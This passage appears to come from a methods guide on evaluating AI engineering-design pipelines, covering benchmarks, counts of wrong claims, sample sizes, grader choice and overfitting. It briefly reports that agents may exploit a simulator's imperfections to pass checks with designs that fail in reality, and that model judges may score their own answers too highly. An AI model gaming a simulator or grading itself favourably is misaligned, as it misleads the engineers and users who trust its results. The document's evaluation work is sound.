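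*Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tests whether models can design working mechanisms. One setting supplies a simulator and lets the agent choose its own tests. Another runs the tests for the agent but reveals only whether each one passed. Because the settings differ in more than one way, the paper treats them as complementary comparisons, not as steps on a single scale.

Extra attempts can also make a pipeline look better than it is. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, let OpenAI's o3 model revise its designs after seeing test results. Its pass rate rose from about a third to almost 60% after ten rounds. A pipeline with ten attempts could therefore beat a baseline with one, even if its other parts didn't improve the designs.

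More time can have a similar effect. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on designing mostly optical devices. GLM 5.3 Flash produced 3 valid designs out of 16 with two hours and 40 simulator tests per task, and 6 with four hours and 60 tests.

The team should test the versions with user confirmation on real users from the tool's intended audience. Before the run, each person should privately record what the converter will power and what matters most to them. Otherwise, the pipeline's suggestion of 3 A could influence the answer that the team later treats as correct. The team should assign people to versions at random, and nobody should do the same brief twice, because they would remember the first result.

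### What to count

A claim is one statement that a grader can mark right or wrong by itself, such as "the inductor is 44 µH".

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wrong claims per design | Invented, false or unsupported claims in the finished design, as a number and as a share of all claims |
| Survival rate | Share of planted errors that remain at the end, with a separate count of wrong values calculated from them |
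| Requirements met | Share of the user's privately recorded requirements that the design satisfies |
| Correct claims wrongly changed | Share of claims that were right in a draft but wrong in the finished design |
| User time | Minutes spent reading, answering and correcting |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, running time and price per design |

The team should count both planted errors and the model's own mistakes. Planted errors are easy to score because the team knows where they are, but they may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes. The pipeline also has to save every draft so that the team can count claims that were correct in one draft and became wrong in a later one.

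Cost can distinguish systems with the same pass rate. In Momeni and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each passed 5 of 26 tasks, at roughly $37, $11 and $5 per task, though Astra's designs scored higher on a finer scale. A manual baseline is also useful. For *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), the two researchers built two of the 18 test models by hand to estimate roughly how long a person would take.

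### Fewer errors or fewer claims

A pipeline can reduce its number of wrong claims simply by making fewer claims. Suppose a finished converter design needs 20 entries, such as part numbers, ratings and calculated values. The table compares an original pipeline with three hypothetical modified versions.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Missing | Wrong share of stated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
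| Deletes half the entries at random | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Omits the entries it is least sure of | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Corrects half the errors | 18 | 2 | 0 | 10% |

Deleting half the claims in a design at random halves the number of wrong claims, on average, without making the remaining ones more reliable. Leaving out doubtful entries also halves the error rate, as correcting the errors does, but the user then has ten blanks to fill. This may still be an improvement, but it is a different kind of improvement from correcting the errors.

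To tell these cases apart, the team should list the required entries before the test and grade each one as correct, wrong or missing. A run that crashes should count as 20 missing entries. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule in a benchmark of legal work, where a missing document fails every criterion it should have met. *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for engineering simulation models, reports two sets of scores. One counts failed runs as zero, and the other covers only the 48% of runs whose models met its basic engineering requirements.

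### How many designs the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in wrong claims from 20% to 10%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If every claim were independent, the number needed in each of the two groups would be

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.09)}{0.1^2} \approx 196$$

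Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power.

Claims from the same design are not independent, because one wrong input voltage can spoil several of them. With *m* claims per design and a correlation of ρ between them, the team has to multiply the number of claims by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$$

With 20 claims per design and a correlation of 0.2, that makes about 940 claims, or 47 designs, in each group.

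Each comparison in the eight-way test uses all 96 designs, setting four versions against the other four, so twelve designs per version are enough to detect a main effect of this size. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many designs.

Using the same briefs for every version also helps, because differences in difficulty between briefs cancel out. If the error rates of two versions have a correlation of 0.5 across briefs, comparing them takes about 25 briefs instead of 47 designs in each group.

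Running the same brief many times is less useful than running different briefs. Xia and colleagues ran each of 61 engineering tasks four times, but estimated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

### Who decides that a claim is wrong

Experts can judge almost any technical claim, but they are slow and miss errors that sound plausible. Two experts should grade each design separately, without knowing which version produced it, and a third should settle disagreements. Only the user's private record can show whether a requirement was real.

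Simulators are more consistent, but they test only the conditions and targets that someone has set. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent may exploit a simulator's imperfections and produce a design that fails in reality. An automated checker can also reject a good design. In *HWE-Bench*, Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026) check circuit boards against fixed wiring rules but acknowledge that no single rule can cover every valid circuit design.

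Model judges are cheap enough to grade thousands of claims, but they may give their own answers higher scores than they deserve. In *PLE* (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 grades the answers to 85 tasks and also gets the highest score. It scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3% in the only agent program that ran both models. The order may be right, but even a slight bias towards its own answers could have put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead. For one of their benchmarks, Xia and colleagues used three judges from different developers, showed them each pair of documents in both orders and took a majority vote. This reduces the risk of bias, although the judges can still share errors.

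Even an unbiased judge can make an improvement look smaller and harder to detect. If the judge flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, a real fall in the rate of wrong claims from 20% to 10% would look like a fall from 20% to 12.5%. Detecting it would take about 376 independent claims per group instead of 196. The team can estimate the judge's error rates by having experts regrade a random sample of claims, including some that the judge did not flag.

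### EngDesign and HWE-Bench

Guo and colleagues' benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, robotics and chip design. Software extracts the design from a model's answer, usually runs it in a simulator, and scores it out of 100 across several items. A design passes only if it meets every requirement. In 2025, the best model, o3, passed 34% of the time, and every model failed all the analog chip tasks.

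In the latest EngDesign result, from September 2026, Xia and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 122 of 244 runs, or 50%. They then had a model repeatedly revise the prompts and software around Opus 4.8, which raised the rate to 54.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with o3's 34%, because they used only the 61 tasks that run without proprietary simulators. No results seem to have appeared for Claude Opus 5.5 or the GPT-6 models.

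EngDesign doesn't count wrong claims, since a design can fail because of one wrong value or ten. Guo and colleagues labeled the causes of failure by hand, and hallucination made up 12% of the labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But they counted only fabricated content as hallucination. They put violated constraints and wrong calculations in separate categories, which together made up another 38% to 43% of the labels.

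HWE-Bench is closer to the converter. It has 300 circuit-board tasks from real projects and data from 2,914 datasheets. A model divides the board into modules, assigns parts, wires each module and joins the modules together. Software then checks the connections and simulates the circuit. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 78% on the connection checks and 68% on the simulations, but only 8% of its designs were completely correct.

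Failures add up here as they do over a long task. If ten independent checks each succeed 78% of the time, all ten will succeed only 8% of the time. The models Qiu, Xiao and Pan tested are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, Momeni and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-6 Astra, which produced valid designs for all 16 of their open-ended tasks but met the performance targets in only two.

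### Evaluating a long engineering task

Long projects are harder to test because a single design can take days of simulation. They also involve more handovers. In *EngiWorld* (2026), agents kept only 11% of their single-program score when they had to coordinate several engineering programs.

*RocketAgent* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that designs thrust chambers, the part of a rocket engine where the propellants burn. A single agent coordinates the calculations and simulations, and engineers approve major changes. The researchers first followed one design from its requirements to a stress simulation. None of the first 74 cooling layouts the agent evaluated was feasible. The agent then switched to a more fuel-rich mixture, which an engineer had authorised in advance for this case, and 8 of the next 70 layouts met the limits. The agent also detected that it had paired one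 layout's temperatures with another layout's geometry, and it repeated the calculation.

This record shows that the system can recover from a mistake, but one design isn't enough to tell how often it makes them. The researchers also didn't run a version without the engineers' approvals, so it's unknown how much those approvals contributed. They estimated token costs of 33 yuan, compared with 210 yuan for three hours of manual work, but didn't count the cost of software, simulation or the supervision still needed.

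Their second test is easier to copy. They tried three changes on a saved design, using both the full system and a reduced one that lacked only the software that tracks outdated results. Before each run, they wrote down which results should become invalid. After a change in the propellant mixture, the full system marked 24 items in 11 stages as outdated, while the reduced system marked none. The full system also rejected an old geometry file that the reduced one accepted. The runs stopped before any simulation began, so they tested the tracking but not the quality of the finished design. A converter team could do the same by listing every value that depends on the input range, then changing that range halfway through a project.

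### What published studies compared

| Study | What varied | Baseline | Designs or people | Did users take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Pipeline and models | Older pipeline | 20 building frames | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Checking and repair agents | One model call per stage | 1 underwater vehicle | No |
| Singh and Pawar | Presence and timing of checks | No checks | 140 questions about accounts | No |
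| Su and colleagues | Whole workflow | One prompt without tools | 2 converters | No |
| Zou and colleagues | Part data, feedback and scoring | Full system | 62 circuits | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Monitoring and replanning | Neither part | 45 tasks | No |
| Guo and colleagues | Model and rounds of feedback | First attempt | 101 tasks, 71 with feedback | No |
| Qiu, Xiao and Pan | Model | None | 300 circuit boards | No |
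| Momeni and colleagues | Model, agent program and budget | Same model, other program or budget | 26 tasks, 16 for program and budget | No |
| He, Mao and colleagues | Tracking of outdated results | No tracking | 1 engine, 3 changes | Engineers, but not in the comparison |
| Yuan and colleagues | Questions before drawing | No questions | 2,469 part descriptions | Mostly simulated |
| Zhou and colleagues | Timing of user checks | One check at the end | 48 people | Yes |
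| He, Demartini and Gadiraju | Plan editing and supervision | Neither | 248 people, 6 errands | Yes |

Neither of the two studies that varied the actions of real users involved technical design. He, Demartini and Gadiraju switched two kinds of user involvement on and off, and Zhang and colleagues switched two automated parts on and off. The eight-way test would combine these approaches.

Many of the design studies are also too small to detect a moderate improvement. Two designs with 20 claims each provide about as much information as eight independent claims. With 26 designs per group, the rate of wrong claims would have to fall from 20% to about 7% for a team to detect the change reliably.

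Larger effects can be detected with fewer designs, as in Yin and colleagues' ablation with seven chips. But a study that records only whether each design works would need about 200 designs per group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%. Only HWE-Bench and the test of simple parts by Yuan and colleagues are that large.

### When the model changes

Changing the language model can affect results more than changing the pipeline. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) tests agents that create editable three-dimensional models. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 in the same agent program raised the score from 50.9% to 61.0%. Two agent programs that both used Opus 5.5 differed by only 3.1 points (confidence interval −1.2 to 7.3).

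The benefit of each part can also change with the model. When Xia and colleagues tuned the software around each of two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 14.1 points on a set of coding tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8, which started from a higher score, gained 6.0. User confirmation could become harmful if a better model's error rate falls below the break-even point. After a major model change, the team should rerun all eight versions, or at least test the full pipeline with each part removed in turn.

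Better models also require a larger test. If a new model gets only 5% of claims wrong, detecting a fall to 2.5% takes about 900 independent claims per group, or 217 designs per group under the same assumptions. Planted errors help here because the team can plant as many as it needs, even if the model rarely makes errors itself.

The team should set some briefs aside and not look at them while it adjusts the pipeline. When Xia and colleagues ran automatic tuning without safeguards against overfitting, the score on the legal tasks used for tuning rose from 89.4 to 92.8, but the average on three other benchmarks rose only from 39.7 to 40.3. A converter team that tunes its checks on the same 12 briefs could likewise end up with a pipeline that works well only on those briefs.
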